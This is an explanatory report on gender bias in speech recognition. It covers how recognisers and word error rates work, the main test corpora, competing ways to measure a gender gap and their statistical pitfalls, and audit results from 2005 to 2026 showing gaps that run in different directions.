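# Gender bias in automatic speech recognition: why error rates differ and whether gender-invariant representations close the gap

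## How speech recognisers work and how their errors are counted

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) software turns recorded speech into text. It is used to caption videos, take dictation and carry out spoken commands. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (Lin, Tsai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 studies, names healthcare, criminal justice and recruitment among the fields that now use speech technology. A recogniser has a gender bias when it makes systematically more errors for speakers of one gender than for speakers of another. *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Herron, Richard and colleagues, 2026) lists some studies that found women at a disadvantage, some that found men at a disadvantage, and others that found both, depending on the subgroup.

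One proposed remedy is to train the recogniser to represent the same words alike internally, whoever says them, in the hope that errors will then even out across genders. To judge whether this works, readers need to know what a recogniser's internal representation is and how researchers count errors.

### From sound to text

When someone says the ten-word sentence "please call my sister before the train leaves on Monday", a microphone records it as a waveform, a series of air-pressure measurements, typically 16,000 per second. The recogniser first condenses these measurements. Whisper, an OpenAI recogniser that researchers on bias often test, cuts the sound into overlapping 25-millisecond windows, starting a new one every 10 milliseconds, and measures the energy in each of 80 frequency bands (Radford, Kim and colleagues, *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, 2022).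 The system described in *wav2vec 2.0* (Baevski, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) processes the waveform directly with a stack of convolutional layers (filters whose settings are adjusted during training) instead of using fixed bands, and produces one list of numbers roughly every 20 milliseconds.

The encoder is the part of the recogniser that turns sound into lists of numbers from which a later part can produce text. In both systems, most of the encoder is a stack of Transformer layers, the kind of neural network also used in large language models. Each layer recalculates the list for every moment using information from the other moments, so the numbers for the first sound of "train" come to depend on the words around it. The last layer produces one list, called an embedding, for about every 20 milliseconds of audio. Each embedding has 1,280 numbers in the largest Whisper model and 768 in the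 smaller of the two wav2vec 2.0 models. A four-second sentence yields about 200 embeddings, and researchers who want a single embedding for the whole sentence usually average them.

Training determines what the individual numbers mean, rather than a person assigning their meanings. The numbers can reflect anything in the sound, including both the words and the speaker's voice.

A decoder then turns the embeddings into text. Connectionist temporal classification (CTC), the simpler method, gives every embedding a probability for each letter and for a "blank" that stands for no new letter. It then merges repeats and drops blanks, so the run c-c-blank-a-l-l-blank-l becomes "call". During training, CTC adds up the probabilities of all the runs that reduce to the correct transcript, so nobody has to mark where each letter begins in the recording.

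Whisper instead has an autoregressive decoder, which writes the transcript piece by piece, basing each new piece on both the embeddings and the text so far. In effect, the decoder contains a language model, and it can write fluent text that the audio barely supports. Radford and colleagues report that early versions of Whisper tended to insert plausible but almost always wrong names for the people speaking, because many transcripts in the training data included such names. In some newer recognisers, the decoder is a full large language model. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) compares several of these, including Granite Speech, with Whisper. Errors can therefore arise in the encoder or the decoder, so a remedy that changes only the encoder may not fix them all.

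### What the encoders learn to predict

Engineers often train a recogniser in two stages. They first pretrain it on a very large amount of audio, from which the encoder learns general features of speech. They then fine-tune it for a specific task on a smaller set of recordings with transcripts. Three systems that recur in research on gender, wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and Whisper, differ mainly in what they learn to predict during pretraining.

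wav2vec 2.0 learns from sound alone. The training program hides about half of the moments in a recording, in stretches of 0.3 seconds on average, and at the same time sorts the sounds into a finite stock of units. For each hidden moment the model has to pick the true unit from 101 candidates. The 100 wrong ones come from elsewhere in the same recording, so all the candidates share one speaker and the voice is no help in telling them apart. Nothing in the task requires the encoder to discard the voice, either.

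In *HuBERT*, Hsu, Bolte and colleagues (2021) replaced this multiple choice with labels prepared in advance. They used k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to sort short slices of speech into 100 groups by sound, and trained the encoder to predict the group number of each hidden slice. Then they clustered the slices again, into 500 groups, using the new encoder's embeddings, and trained a second time on these better labels. The groups are crude, but Hsu and colleagues argue that being consistent matters more than being correct.

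Radford and colleagues trained Whisper's encoder and decoder together from the start to predict the transcripts that came with 680,000 hours of audio from the internet. Engineers call this weak supervision because nobody guarantees that the transcripts are accurate (*Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era*, 2025). Whisper works without fine-tuning, though researchers often fine-tune it.

wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT learn only to predict sounds in the first stage, so they need the second stage, fine-tuning, to produce text. Baevski and colleagues added an output layer to wav2vec 2.0 and trained it with CTC on transcribed speech. They updated only the new layer for the first 10,000 steps, then the Transformer layers as well, and kept the convolutional layers at the bottom fixed throughout. With ten minutes of transcribed speech (48 recordings) and some help from a separate language model,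 their larger model made about one error in twenty words on clear read English. Because fine-tuning changes the encoder, researchers can also add a second objective at this stage, such as a penalty on embeddings that differ between women and men. A drawback, as Radford and colleagues warn, is that the model can learn patterns that hold only in the fine-tuning dataset.

### Word error rate

The standard measure of a recogniser's accuracy is the word error rate (WER). A person transcribes the recording, and a program then finds the smallest number of edits that separates the recogniser's text from that reference. There are three kinds of edit: a substitution (a wrong word), a deletion (a missing word) and an insertion (an extra word). With *S*, *D* and *I* for their numbers and *N* for the number of words in the reference,

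WER = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*.

Suppose a speaker says "please call my sister before the train leaves on Monday" and the recogniser returns "please call my sitter before train leaves early on Monday". The recogniser has replaced "sister" with "sitter", dropped "the" and added "early". That makes three errors in ten reference words, a word error rate (WER) of 30%. The program has to align the two texts before counting, because a position-by-position comparison would give four errors, with the missing "the" shifting "train" and "leaves" out of place.

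The WER can exceed 100% because the number of insertions is unlimited, while *N* counts only the words in the reference. If someone says "stop" and the recogniser writes "stop it right now", the WER is 300%. Without insertions, the WER cannot exceed 100%, which is the score of a recogniser that returns nothing and so deletes every word. Scores above 100% also occur on real test sets. Radford and colleagues report 140.3% for a large Whisper model on Amharic. A few transcripts with many insertions can raise the average WER for a whole group of speakers.

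WER also counts as errors some differences that no reader would call mistakes, such as a contraction that the reference splits in two. Radford and colleagues therefore standardise both texts before comparing them. On several datasets this cut the measured WER by up to half, with no change to the recogniser, so WERs from two papers are comparable only if both treated the text alike. The references also contain errors. In *Towards measuring fairness in speech recognition*, Veliche, Huang and colleagues (2024) had an expert check 200 of their human transcripts and found a WER of 1.47%.

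Where it is unclear what counts as a word, researchers report a character error rate, which counts errors in characters instead of words. Ardila, Branson and colleagues (2019), in *Common Voice*, recommend this measure for languages like Mandarin and Turkish, and Attanasio, Savoldi and colleagues (2024), in *Twists, Humps, and Pebbles*, use it for Japanese and Yoruba.

A group's WER also depends on how it is averaged. If one speaker supplies 90 recordings with a WER of 5% and another supplies 10 with a WER of 25%, the group's WER is 7% when averaged over recordings but 15% when averaged over speakers. Herron and colleagues argue for averaging within each speaker first, because otherwise a speaker with many recordings would dominate the group's average. This isn't possible with every corpus. FLEURS, a multilingual test set, does not identify its speakers, so Attanasio and colleagues had to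 use software to guess which recordings came from the same person.

### The recordings

A handful of corpora (collections of recorded speech with transcripts) supply most of the evidence on gender.

- Fair-Speech contains 26,471 voice commands from 593 people in the United States, 321 women and 272 men. Veliche and colleagues, at Meta, paid them to record commands in their own words in answer to prompts.
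- Common Voice is Mozilla's collection of sentences that volunteers read aloud in many languages. Other volunteers vote on whether each recording matches its text.
- LibriSpeech, which OpenSLR distributes, holds about 1,000 hours of English from public-domain audiobooks. It has an easier test set, "clean", and a harder one, "other".
- FLEURS has the same Wikipedia sentences in 102 languages, with about 12 hours of reading for each. Conneau, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *FLEURS*, aimed for at least 30% of each sex where possible.
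- VoxPopuli consists of speeches in the European Parliament from 2009 to 2020, about 1,800 hours of them with transcripts. Women make up 29.6% of the English speakers, by the count of Wang, Rivière and colleagues (2021), in *VoxPopuli*.
- EdAcc, the Edinburgh International Accents of English Corpus, is almost 40 hours of video calls between people who know each other, with more than 40 self-described accents. Sanabria, Bogoychev and colleagues (2023), in *The Edinburgh International Accents of English Corpus*, report a rough balance of men and women.

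Error rates depend heavily on the choice of test corpus. Sanabria and colleagues tested Whisper and a version of wav2vec 2.0 that they had fine-tuned on LibriSpeech. On LibriSpeech's clean test set the two had similar WERs, 2.7% for Whisper and 2.9% for wav2vec 2.0. On EdAcc Whisper's rose to 19.7% and wav2vec 2.0's to 36.1%, so a comparison on LibriSpeech alone would have missed most of the difference between the two systems. Test speech is in-domain when it comes from the same corpus as the training speech, and out-of-domain otherwise. For the fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0, LibriSpeech was in-domain and EdAcc was out-of-domain.

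### What the gender labels record

In this research, "women" and "men" are speakers labelled that way in a corpus's metadata. Speakers usually chose the label themselves, as in Fair-Speech and Common Voice, but VoxPopuli's labels come from the European Parliament's website.

Speech datasets include very few speakers who are not labelled male or female. Veliche and colleagues left non-binary participants out of Fair-Speech because there were too few recordings from them. Attanasio and colleagues could test Common Voice's "Other" category in only five languages, with 8 to 86 recordings per language, and they treat the result as exploratory. Among the speech-technology corpora that *Queer inclusion in speech datasets* (2026) audits, only EdAcc lets people describe their gender in their own words, and Sanabria and colleagues found that genders other than male and female were underrepresented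 even there.

Many speakers have no usable gender label. *Causally Disentangled Contrastive Learning for Multilingual Speaker Embeddings* (2026) uses a release of the English Common Voice with 98,579 speakers and, to compare two groups, drops the 39% whose gender is undefined, non-binary or transgender. Most of these probably left the field empty, since the audit found no openly transgender or non-binary contributors in the Common Voice data it examined. Speakers who fill in the field may differ from those who don't. In the Pashto part of Common Voice, according to *From Scarcity to Scale* (2026), about 42% of the clips have no gender label, and most of the labelled ones come from women. When the researchers listened to 300 of the unlabelled clips, many sounded male to them. They offer this as an illustration, not a measurement, but it suggests that a comparison by label can miss many of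 the men in a corpus.

### How voices differ, on average

Average male and female voices differ mainly in two acoustic properties, pitch and formant frequencies. Pitch depends on how fast the vocal folds vibrate. *Spontaneous Voice Gender Imitation Abilities in Adult Speakers* gives averages of about 120 vibrations per second (120 Hz) for men and 200 Hz for women. Formants are the resonances of the vocal tract, the passage from the larynx to the lips. Men's formants are lower on average because their vocal tracts are longer, averaging 18 centimetres compared with 15 for women.

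These are averages, and the groups overlap. *Assessment of Two Audio-Recording Methods for Remote Collection of Vocal Biomarkers* reports a mean pitch of 189 Hz for women and 123 Hz for men in recorded readings, with a standard deviation of nearly 30 Hz in each group. A man at 165 Hz, one and a half standard deviations above the male mean, speaks at a higher pitch than a woman at 160 Hz, one standard deviation below the female mean. The non-binary speakers averaged 157 Hz and varied more than the women or the men. In phone interviews, the means for women and men were closer together, at 171 and 133 Hz.

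Anatomy accounts for only part of the difference between women's and men's voices. *Gendered speech development in early childhood* explains that speakers can make their voices sound more masculine or more feminine by raising or lowering the larynx, pushing out the lips or tensing the vocal folds. These habits differ between cultures. *Sexual Identity, Gender-Nonconformity, and Acoustic Speech Characteristics* cites findings that women and men differ more in pitch in Japanese than in Dutch, and connects this with what Japanese culture values in a voice. The findings are mixed, however, as Attanasio and colleagues cite work in which the pitch difference between women and men is smaller among Japanese speakers than among English speakers.

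Formants are harder for a recogniser to handle than pitch because they also distinguish one vowel from another. The same vowel has different formants in a long vocal tract than in a short one. Human listeners have to estimate the length of a speaker's tract to recognise the words, according to *Development of voice perception is dissociated across gender cues in school-age children*, and speakers can alter that length far less than their pitch. Lin and colleagues point out that a speaker's traits cannot be deleted from speech the way a gendered word can be deleted from a text without affecting the rest, because the words, the accent and the speaker's identity share the same moments and frequencies. Crude attempts to remove a trait, they note, often damage the words as well.

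## What counts as a gender gap

Suppose a recogniser has a WER of 5% for women and 10% for men, and after retraining, its WERs on the same recordings are 6% and 11.5%. Researchers measure the gender gap in several ways, and whether it has narrowed here depends on the measure. The difference between the two WERs has grown from 5 to 5.5 percentage points, but the ratio of the men's WER to the women's has fallen from 2 to about 1.9.

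### Five measures on one example

Let *H* be the higher of the two groups' WERs (here men's), *L* the lower (women's) and *A* the overall WER, which is the average of *H* and *L* if the groups are the same size.

| Measure | Formula | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute difference | *H* − *L* | 5 points | 5.5 points |
| Relative difference | (*H* − *L*) / *L* | 100% | 92% |
| Ratio of worst to best group | *H* / *L* | 2.00 | 1.92 |
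| Mean absolute deviation from the overall rate | average of (*H* − *A*) and (*A* − *L*) | 2.5 points | 2.75 points |
| Word error rate reduction, worse-served group | (old *H* − new *H*) / old *H* | | −15% |

The absolute difference widens by half a percentage point, but the relative difference narrows because women's WER rises by 20% and men's by 15%. The ratio equals the relative difference plus one, so the two always move together.

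The mean absolute deviation is the average absolute difference between each group's WER and the overall WER. With two groups, it is always half the absolute difference between their WERs, so it adds nothing to a comparison of women and men. It becomes useful with three or more groups, such as age bands. Herron, Hjuler and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Become Unfair?*, preferred it to the difference between the best and worst groups, which ignores the groups in between.

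Word error rate reduction measures whether recognition improved for the group with the higher error rate, but it doesn't measure the gap between groups. Here the negative value means that men's error rate rose. The reduction can also be positive while the gap grows. If men's error rate fell from 10% to 9% and women's from 5% to 3%, the reduction for men would be 10%, but both the absolute and the relative difference would widen.

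Papers define "relative gap" differently. If the WER is 5% for women and 10% for men, dividing the difference by the women's WER gives a gap of 100%. Attanasio and colleagues divide by the men's WER, which gives 50%. In their benchmarking paper, Herron and colleagues express each group's distance from the overall WER as a percentage of that WER, then subtract the lowest result from the highest, which gives 67%. Readers therefore have to check the denominator before comparing relative gaps from different papers.

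The relative gap also depends on whether one counts errors or successes. *Using Inequality Measures to Incorporate Environmental Justice into Regulatory Analyses* notes that relative inequality in disease likewise depends on whether one counts the sick or the healthy. In the example, word accuracy (100% minus WER) goes from 95 to 94% for women and from 90 to 88.5% for men. The ratio of women's accuracy to men's rises slightly, from 1.056 to 1.062, so the relative gap in accuracy widens while the relative gap in errors narrows. The absolute difference between women and men is the same for accuracy as for errors.

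### Relative or absolute

Attanasio and colleagues chose a relative measure so that they could compare gaps across languages, because recognisers make far more errors in some languages than in others. They also acknowledge a drawback, which is that the same relative gap can represent very different numbers of errors. If men's WER is 2%, a relative gap of 10% is 0.2 points, or one extra error in 500 words, which few users would notice. If men's WER is 20%, the same relative gap is 2 points, or one extra error in 50 words, which adds several errors to every page of a transcript. Relative gaps also become less stable as recognisers improve, because a tiny change in a small WER is a large percentage of it.

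A relative measure of the gap stays the same when WER rises by the same proportion for every group, while an absolute measure stays the same when WER rises by the same number of percentage points for every group. Choosing which of these counts as "no change in inequality" is a value judgement, as *When the technical is also normative* argues about measures of health inequality.

The choice of measure affects what readers conclude, even when they can see the raw numbers. Harper, King and Young (2013), in *Impact of Selective Evidence Presentation on Judgments of Health Inequality Trends*, gave 40 students made-up death rates for two populations before and after a health programme. In some scenarios the absolute gap shrank while the relative gap grew. With the rates alone, about a third of the students concluded that inequality had increased. After also seeing a graph of the ratio, 70% of one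 group concluded this, compared with 25% of the group that saw a graph of the difference. Harper and colleagues recommend reporting both the absolute and relative gaps.

The same conflict arises with real recognisers. In *Casual Conversations Dataset Transcriptions*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned a recogniser and cut its WER from 7.1 to 6.0% for women and from 9.8 to 8.5% for men. The absolute gap fell from 2.7 to 2.5 points, while the relative gap rose from 37 to 42%. Reporting only the relative gap would have made the fine-tuning look like a failure, even though it reduced errors for both groups.

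### Levelling down

In the invented example, a paper that gave only the relative gap would make the opposite mistake and report progress when recognition had got worse for both groups. This is levelling down, or narrowing a gap by making the better-served group worse off. A clearer case would be a recogniser whose WER rose from 5 to 10% for women and stayed at 10% for men. Every gap measure would then show equality, though recognition had improved for neither group.

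Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that developers across machine learning often narrow gaps by making results worse for the better-off group, because they measure fairness only as the distance between groups. They object to losses that do nothing for the disadvantaged group. If developers could lower men's WER from 10 to 7% only by letting women's rise from 5 to 6%, that would be a trade-off, and people could reasonably disagree about whether to make it. Distinguishing a trade-off from a pure loss requires the WERs for both men and women before and after the change, because the gap can shrink in either case.

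### What an average hides

Suppose every recording from one group has a WER of 10%, while in the other group four in five recordings are transcribed without error and the rest have a WER of 50%. If the recordings are equally long, both groups average 10% and no measure in the table shows a gap, even though a fifth of the second group's transcripts are probably useless.

Researchers can catch this by choosing a WER above which a transcript stops being usable and comparing the share of women's and men's recordings above it. Attanasio and colleagues did so for Whisper on FLEURS, with 20% as the limit. The shares were about equal in Dutch, but in Arabic 40% of women's recordings and half of men's were over the limit. The result depends on the limit chosen, and the Arabic gap disappeared at a WER limit of about 40%. Plotting the shares for every possible limit, as they also did, is therefore safer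 than picking one. A suitable limit depends on the use, since errors that are tolerable in a web search would be dangerous in a medical note.

### Why the number of speakers matters

A test set is a sample of people, and a different sample would give a different gap. Recordings by the same person share a voice, an accent and often a microphone, so their error rates tend to be similar. A thousand recordings from ten women therefore give a much more precise estimate of the error rate for those ten than for women in general.

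The usual way to estimate the uncertainty is the bootstrap, which imitates the drawing of new samples by resampling the one at hand. Liu, Zhang and colleagues resampled speakers. For a test set with 30 women and 30 men, their procedure works like this:

1. Draw 30 women at random from the 30, returning each to the pool before the next draw, so that some come up twice and others not at all. Take all the recordings of each woman drawn. Do the same for the men.
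2. Compute the two WERs and the gap between them.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and sort the 1,000 gaps by size.
4. Take the range from the 25th to the 975th as the 95% confidence interval. If it excludes zero, the gap is statistically significant.

Resampling individual recordings instead of whole speakers makes the confidence interval too narrow. Liu and Peng (2019), in *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap*, simulated 3,000 recordings and two recognisers with true WERs of 10% and 9.5%. They grouped the recordings into blocks of 30, each representing one speaker, and made the errors within a block correlate. When they resampled individual recordings, the 95% intervals contained the true difference only 41% of the time at the strongest correlation they tried, 0.4, and 78% of the time at a correlation of 0.05. When they resampled whole blocks, the figure stayed close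 to 95% at every correlation. Their simulation compares two recognisers, but the same reasoning applies to comparing two groups of speakers.

Some recent work still resamples recordings rather than speakers. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* does this for its intervals on Fair-Speech, which are probably too narrow because each person contributed about 45 recordings on average. One obstacle to resampling speakers is that the corpus does not identify them, according to Herron, Hjuler and colleagues, who clustered the recordings to guess which came from the same person. *Modeling Dependent Structure for Utterances in ASR Evaluation* (2022) offers a general method for such cases, which infers blocks of dependent recordings from the data and then resamples the blocks.

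Attanasio and colleagues took 1,000 random subsamples, keeping the mix of speakers steady, and ran a t-test on the subsample averages. This appears to treat the subsamples as independent observations. If so, almost any gap becomes significant with enough subsamples, and the p-values are weak evidence of whether the result would hold for new speakers.

Veliche and colleagues used a regression instead of resampling. Their model predicts the number of errors from the speaker's group and an error level specific to each speaker. It estimates the ratio of the groups' WERs, with a confidence interval that accounts for differences between individuals.

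### What 30 speakers per gender can detect

Herron and colleagues derive how many speakers a comparison needs. Turned around, their formula gives the smallest gap that a test set can reliably detect:

smallest gap = (1.96 + 0.84) × *σ* × √(2/*n*).

Here *n* is the number of speakers per gender and *σ* is the standard deviation of WER among speakers of the same gender. The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of declaring a gap where there is none, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a gap that exists. The calculation assumes that *σ* is the same for both genders and that WER is averaged over speakers. It is only a rough guide, since WERs are usually skewed.

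With 30 speakers per gender, the smallest detectable gap is 0.72 × *σ*, where *σ* is the standard deviation across speakers. *Assessing the accuracy of automatic speech recognition for psychotherapy* reports a standard deviation of 12 points among 100 patients in recorded therapy sessions. With that as a realistic *σ*, the smallest detectable gap is 8.7 points. If the speech were easier to recognize and *σ* were 5 points, the smallest detectable gap would be 3.6 points.

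At the larger spread, a study with 30 speakers per gender would therefore have only about a 36% chance of detecting the 5-point gap in the invented example. It would need 91 speakers per gender for an 80% chance, and about 565 per gender for the same chance of detecting a 2-point gap. Recording more speech from the same people helps only a little, because it makes each person's WER more precise but doesn't reduce the differences between people.

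Testing whether a new training method changed the gap is easier, because both recognisers can transcribe the same speakers. The smallest detectable change then depends on how much the change in WER varies from speaker to speaker. If its standard deviation is 3 points, a test with 30 speakers per gender can detect a change of 2.2 points in the absolute gap, but the half-point widening in the example is still too small to detect.

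### Raw and matched gaps

A raw gap is the difference in word error rate (WER) between all the women and all the men in a corpus. A matched gap is the difference between women and men whose recordings are alike in other ways, such as text, recording quality, accent and age. Suppose a recogniser has a WER of 20% for one accent and 5% for another, whatever the speaker's gender. If 60% of the men and 20% of the women in the corpus have the first accent, and the rest have the second, the WER is 14% for men and 8% for women. The raw gap is 6 points, but the gap between women and men with the same accent is zero.

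Something similar seems to have happened with Fair-Speech. Men's WER there is about twice women's, but far more of the men are African American, a group with high WERs in this corpus. Herron and colleagues dropped noisy recordings and extreme outliers, then compared only subgroups that differed in gender and matched on age, ethnicity, first language and socioeconomic background. The overall difference between women and men was no longer significant, though women did much worse in some subgroups and men in others. Matching left few speakers in each subgroup, so the comparison could have missed a modest gap. Still, the result shows that the raw difference is a poor estimate of gender's own effect.

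Dropping outliers is debatable. Herron and colleagues argue that an extreme WER probably reflects something particular to the speaker and not the group. But people whose speech the recogniser gets almost entirely wrong are also the ones it harms most, so it makes sense to report results with and without them.

What to match on depends on the question. Herron and colleagues recommend matching on text when the aim is to isolate the effect of the voice. But if women and men use different words when they talk to a device, matching on text removes part of the difference that users experience. For someone deciding whether to deploy a recogniser, the raw gap matters more, provided that the test speakers resemble the likely users.

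### Are equal error rates the right goal?

Each measure corresponds to a different idea of fairness.

- The absolute difference and the mean absolute deviation express a demand for equal error rates, with every extra error per hundred words counting the same.
- The relative difference and the ratio express the same demand in proportional terms, so that a gap of one point matters more when errors are rare.
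- The share of recordings above a limit expresses sufficiency, the view that everyone should get service that is good enough.
- Word error rate reduction for the worse-served group expresses priority, the view that gains matter most for those who are worst off.
- A matched gap expresses conditional parity, the demand that people in the same circumstances get equally good results.

Attanasio and colleagues use "demographic parity" to mean equal error rates, while Lin and colleagues reserve the term for systems whose outputs are the same across groups. Applied strictly to a recogniser, Lin and colleagues' definition would require women and men to receive the same transcripts whatever they had said. Equalised odds is closer to what people usually want. It requires the same chance of a correct result for inputs with the same right answer. A raw difference in WER tests this only in part, since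 the two groups may have said different things.

One argument for equal error rates is that errors waste people's time and lose them opportunities, and gender doesn't justify giving some people more errors than others. Errors can also be insulting. Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021), in *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, found that recognition failures made African American users feel othered. Their study is about race, but Attanasio and colleagues similarly worry that worse service for women feeds the stereotype of the female voice as "shrill" or "incorrect". Such harm comes from being served worse than others, so a recogniser could cause it even if its WER were tolerable for everyone.

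Mittelstadt and colleagues object that equality pursued for its own sake permits levelling down, which they argue is hard to defend on most theories of justice, including those based on priority, sufficiency, or a concern for welfare alongside equality. They propose minimum rate constraints, under which developers set a level of performance that every group must reach and improve results for any group below it. For a recogniser, the rule might be a WER of at most 8% for each gender. In the example, men miss that target before retraining and miss it by more afterwards, so the retraining is not progress under this rule.

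A minimum accuracy standard also has weaknesses, because someone has to choose it and it permits large gaps between groups that meet it. For example, WERs of 1% for women and 8% for men could both meet the minimum. Equality can therefore still be a goal alongside accuracy, although the objection to levelling down counts against making it the only goal. A remedy would satisfy both sides if it lowered the worse-served group's WER without raising the other group's, and shrank the absolute difference between them.

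## Which speakers are recognised worse

Researchers have compared recognition of women's and men's speech for more than twenty years, and their results still conflict. Some of the disagreement comes from differences between recognisers, but much comes from who the speakers were and what they were doing when recorded.

### Audits from 2005 to 2021

*Do speech recognizers prefer female speakers?* (Adda-Decker and Lamel, 2005) analysed about 20 hours of broadcast and telephone speech in American English and French. The word error rate was consistently lower for women, with differences of 0.7 to 7% depending on the language and type of speech.

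Twelve years later, *Gender and Dialect Bias in YouTube's Automatic Captions* (Tatman, 2017) found the opposite, with a higher WER for women. Tatman checked YouTube's captions for 80 people, eight women and eight men from each of California, Georgia, New England, New Zealand and Scotland. They had filmed themselves doing an "accent challenge", reading out words whose pronunciation varies from place to place, such as "caramel" and "route". The test statistic implies a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations between the average woman and the average man, which is large. The difference varied with dialect and was largest in New Zealand and New England. Women were not reliably recognised better in any region.

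This test was unusually hard because the words came one at a time, without the surrounding sentence that a recogniser normally uses. Google also objected to Tatman's early results, telling The Daily Dot that the sample was fairly small and that its own 2015 research had found a WER 10% lower for women.

A follow-up, *Effects of Talker Dialect, Gender & Race on Accuracy of Bing Speech* (Tatman and Kasten, 2017), tested YouTube's captions again, along with Microsoft's Bing Speech, and found no reliable gender difference in either. The accuracy of YouTube's captions did differ reliably by dialect and race. The follow-up covered only American dialects, so it included no New Zealanders, who showed one of the two largest gender differences in the first study. YouTube may also have changed its recogniser between the two studies.

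Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, tested commercial recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. Averaged over the five systems, the WERs were:

| | Women | Men | Absolute gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black speakers | 30% | 41% | 11 points | 1.37 |
| White speakers | 17% | 21% | 4 points | 1.24 |

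Men were recognised less accurately than women among both Black and white speakers, but the gap was nearly three times as large among Black speakers. A single figure for the gender gap in this sample would therefore depend on how many of the speakers were Black. The researchers had matched Black speakers with white ones by age, gender and length of recording, but they had not matched women with men, so they also fitted regressions that controlled for race, age and recording length. These too showed a much larger gender gap among Black speakers.

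The Black men may have been recognised worse than the Black women because they spoke a more distinctive dialect. Koenecke and colleagues counted features of African American Vernacular English, such as leaving out "is" in "he a pastor", in 52 recordings of men and 98 of women. They found 0.13 features per word for men and 0.096 for women. That fits the error rates, but the samples are small and the difference is about one and a half times its standard error, so it could easily be chance.

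On audiobooks, the direction reverses again. Garnerin, Rossato and Besacier (2021), in *Investigating the Impact of Gender Representation in ASR Training Data*, trained a recogniser on LibriSpeech with equal numbers of books read by women and men. Its WER on the clean test set was 11.0% for women and 9.1% for men. With only 40 test speakers, this difference was not significant at their 1% threshold, though it would have been at the usual 5%.

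These studies differ in many ways that could affect the results, including the recogniser, the speakers, the dialects and whether people were reading aloud or talking. To find out which of these differences affect the results, researchers need to run the same recognisers on several kinds of speech.

### Two recognisers in 19 languages

In 2024, Attanasio and colleagues tested how well Whisper and SeamlessM4T, a multilingual recogniser and translator from Meta, recognise women's and men's speech. They used read sentences from Common Voice and FLEURS in 19 languages, and speeches from VoxPopuli in 11 of those languages. For every comparison, they drew equal numbers of recordings by women and men and kept the mix of speakers steady.

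On average, both models recognised women better than men on FLEURS and VoxPopuli, but not on Common Voice. The better-recognised gender also varied by language. These results surprised the researchers because the data used to train recognisers tends to contain less speech from women than from men.

The size of the gap also depended on the corpus. The widest gaps were on Common Voice, some of them against women and some against men. In most languages on FLEURS, SeamlessM4T's WER was between 10% lower and 11% higher for women than for men. With an average WER of about 20%, that is about 2 percentage points either way. The gaps were smaller on VoxPopuli, even though speech varies more when people aren't reading from a fixed text. The two models' gaps were also very similar there in most languages, including French, German and Spanish. They often differed on the read sentences, so the gap in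 a given language doesn't depend only on how women and men speak it.

Pitch, loudness, speaking rate and vocabulary explained little of this variation.

The same study gives some of the few published figures for people who chose Common Voice's label "Other" instead of "Male" or "Female". The table shows how much higher their WER was than men's, as a percentage of men's WER.

| | Catalan | German | Spanish | French |
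|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | +4.7% | +37.2% | −2.0% | +5.2% |
| SeamlessM4T | +52.8% | +17.2% | +11.4% | −0.5% |

In English, SeamlessM4T's WER was 38.7% higher for the "Other" group than for men. The "Other" group is recognised worse in most of these comparisons, and several of the gaps are larger than the typical gap between women and men. But there are only 8 to 86 recordings per language, so one or two difficult speakers or bad microphones could produce any of these results. In Catalan, the same 8 recordings give a gap of 5% with one model and 53% with the other. These results justify collecting more recordings, but they are not enough to conclude how well recognisers work for non-binary people.

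### Recognisers tested in 2025 and 2026

*Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, published in April 2026, compares nine recognisers on two English corpora, Fair-Speech and a recent release of Common Voice with about 16,400 test recordings. The last five recognisers in the table use a large language model as the decoder. The WERs are in per cent:

| Recogniser | Common Voice, women | Common Voice, men | Fair-Speech, women | Fair-Speech, men | Fair-Speech, ratio of men to women |
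|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 26.9 | 24.5 | 27.5 | 37.9 | 1.38 |
| Whisper small | 18.3 | 17.5 | 8.5 | 15.3 | 1.79 |
| Whisper medium | 13.7 | 13.0 | 7.4 | 10.5 | 1.42 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 11.1 | 11.1 | 6.8 | 9.0 | 1.33 |
| Qwen3-ASR 0.6B | 11.0 | 10.6 | 3.6 | 8.8 | 2.42 |
| Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | 8.0 | 8.0 | 3.1 | 6.8 | 2.18 |
| Canary-Qwen 2.5B | 8.6 | 7.7 | 4.6 | 9.1 | 1.95 |
| Granite Speech 2B | 10.7 | 10.3 | 7.3 | 11.2 | 1.53 |
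| Granite Speech 8B | 11.0 | 10.7 | 6.4 | 10.1 | 1.59 |

On Common Voice, women's WER is the same as men's or slightly higher for every recogniser, and never more than 1.12 times as high. On Fair-Speech, men's WER is higher for every recogniser, and is 1.5 to 2.4 times women's for the five with a large language model. Since the recognisers are the same, something about the recordings must account for the reversal.

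The ratios alone are a poor guide for choosing a recogniser. Whisper large-v3 has the lowest ratio on Fair-Speech and Qwen3-ASR 1.7B has one of the highest, yet Qwen3-ASR makes fewer errors than Whisper for both women and men. wav2vec 2.0 has the second-lowest ratio, 1.38, but the widest absolute gap, more than 10 points, because it makes so many errors for everyone.

Tests on FLEURS show little difference between women and men. *AHELM* (2025) benchmarks 14 audio-language models, which are chatbots that accept sound as well as text, and three systems that pair an ordinary speech recogniser with a text-only language model. It tests fairness by having each model transcribe the same FLEURS sentences in a man's voice and in a woman's, then comparing the WERs with a paired t-test. Most models showed no significant difference. A May 2025 preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro did show one, though the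 paper gives the p-value as 0.01 in one place and 0.02 in another.

That is weak evidence of bias even in Gemini. If none of the 17 systems had a real gap, testing each at the 5% level would still produce nearly one false alarm on average. A standard correction (dividing the 5% threshold by the number of tests) would require a p-value below 0.003. The test also doesn't account for which recordings share a speaker, so it probably overstates the certainty. But a non-significant result doesn't show that a gap is zero.

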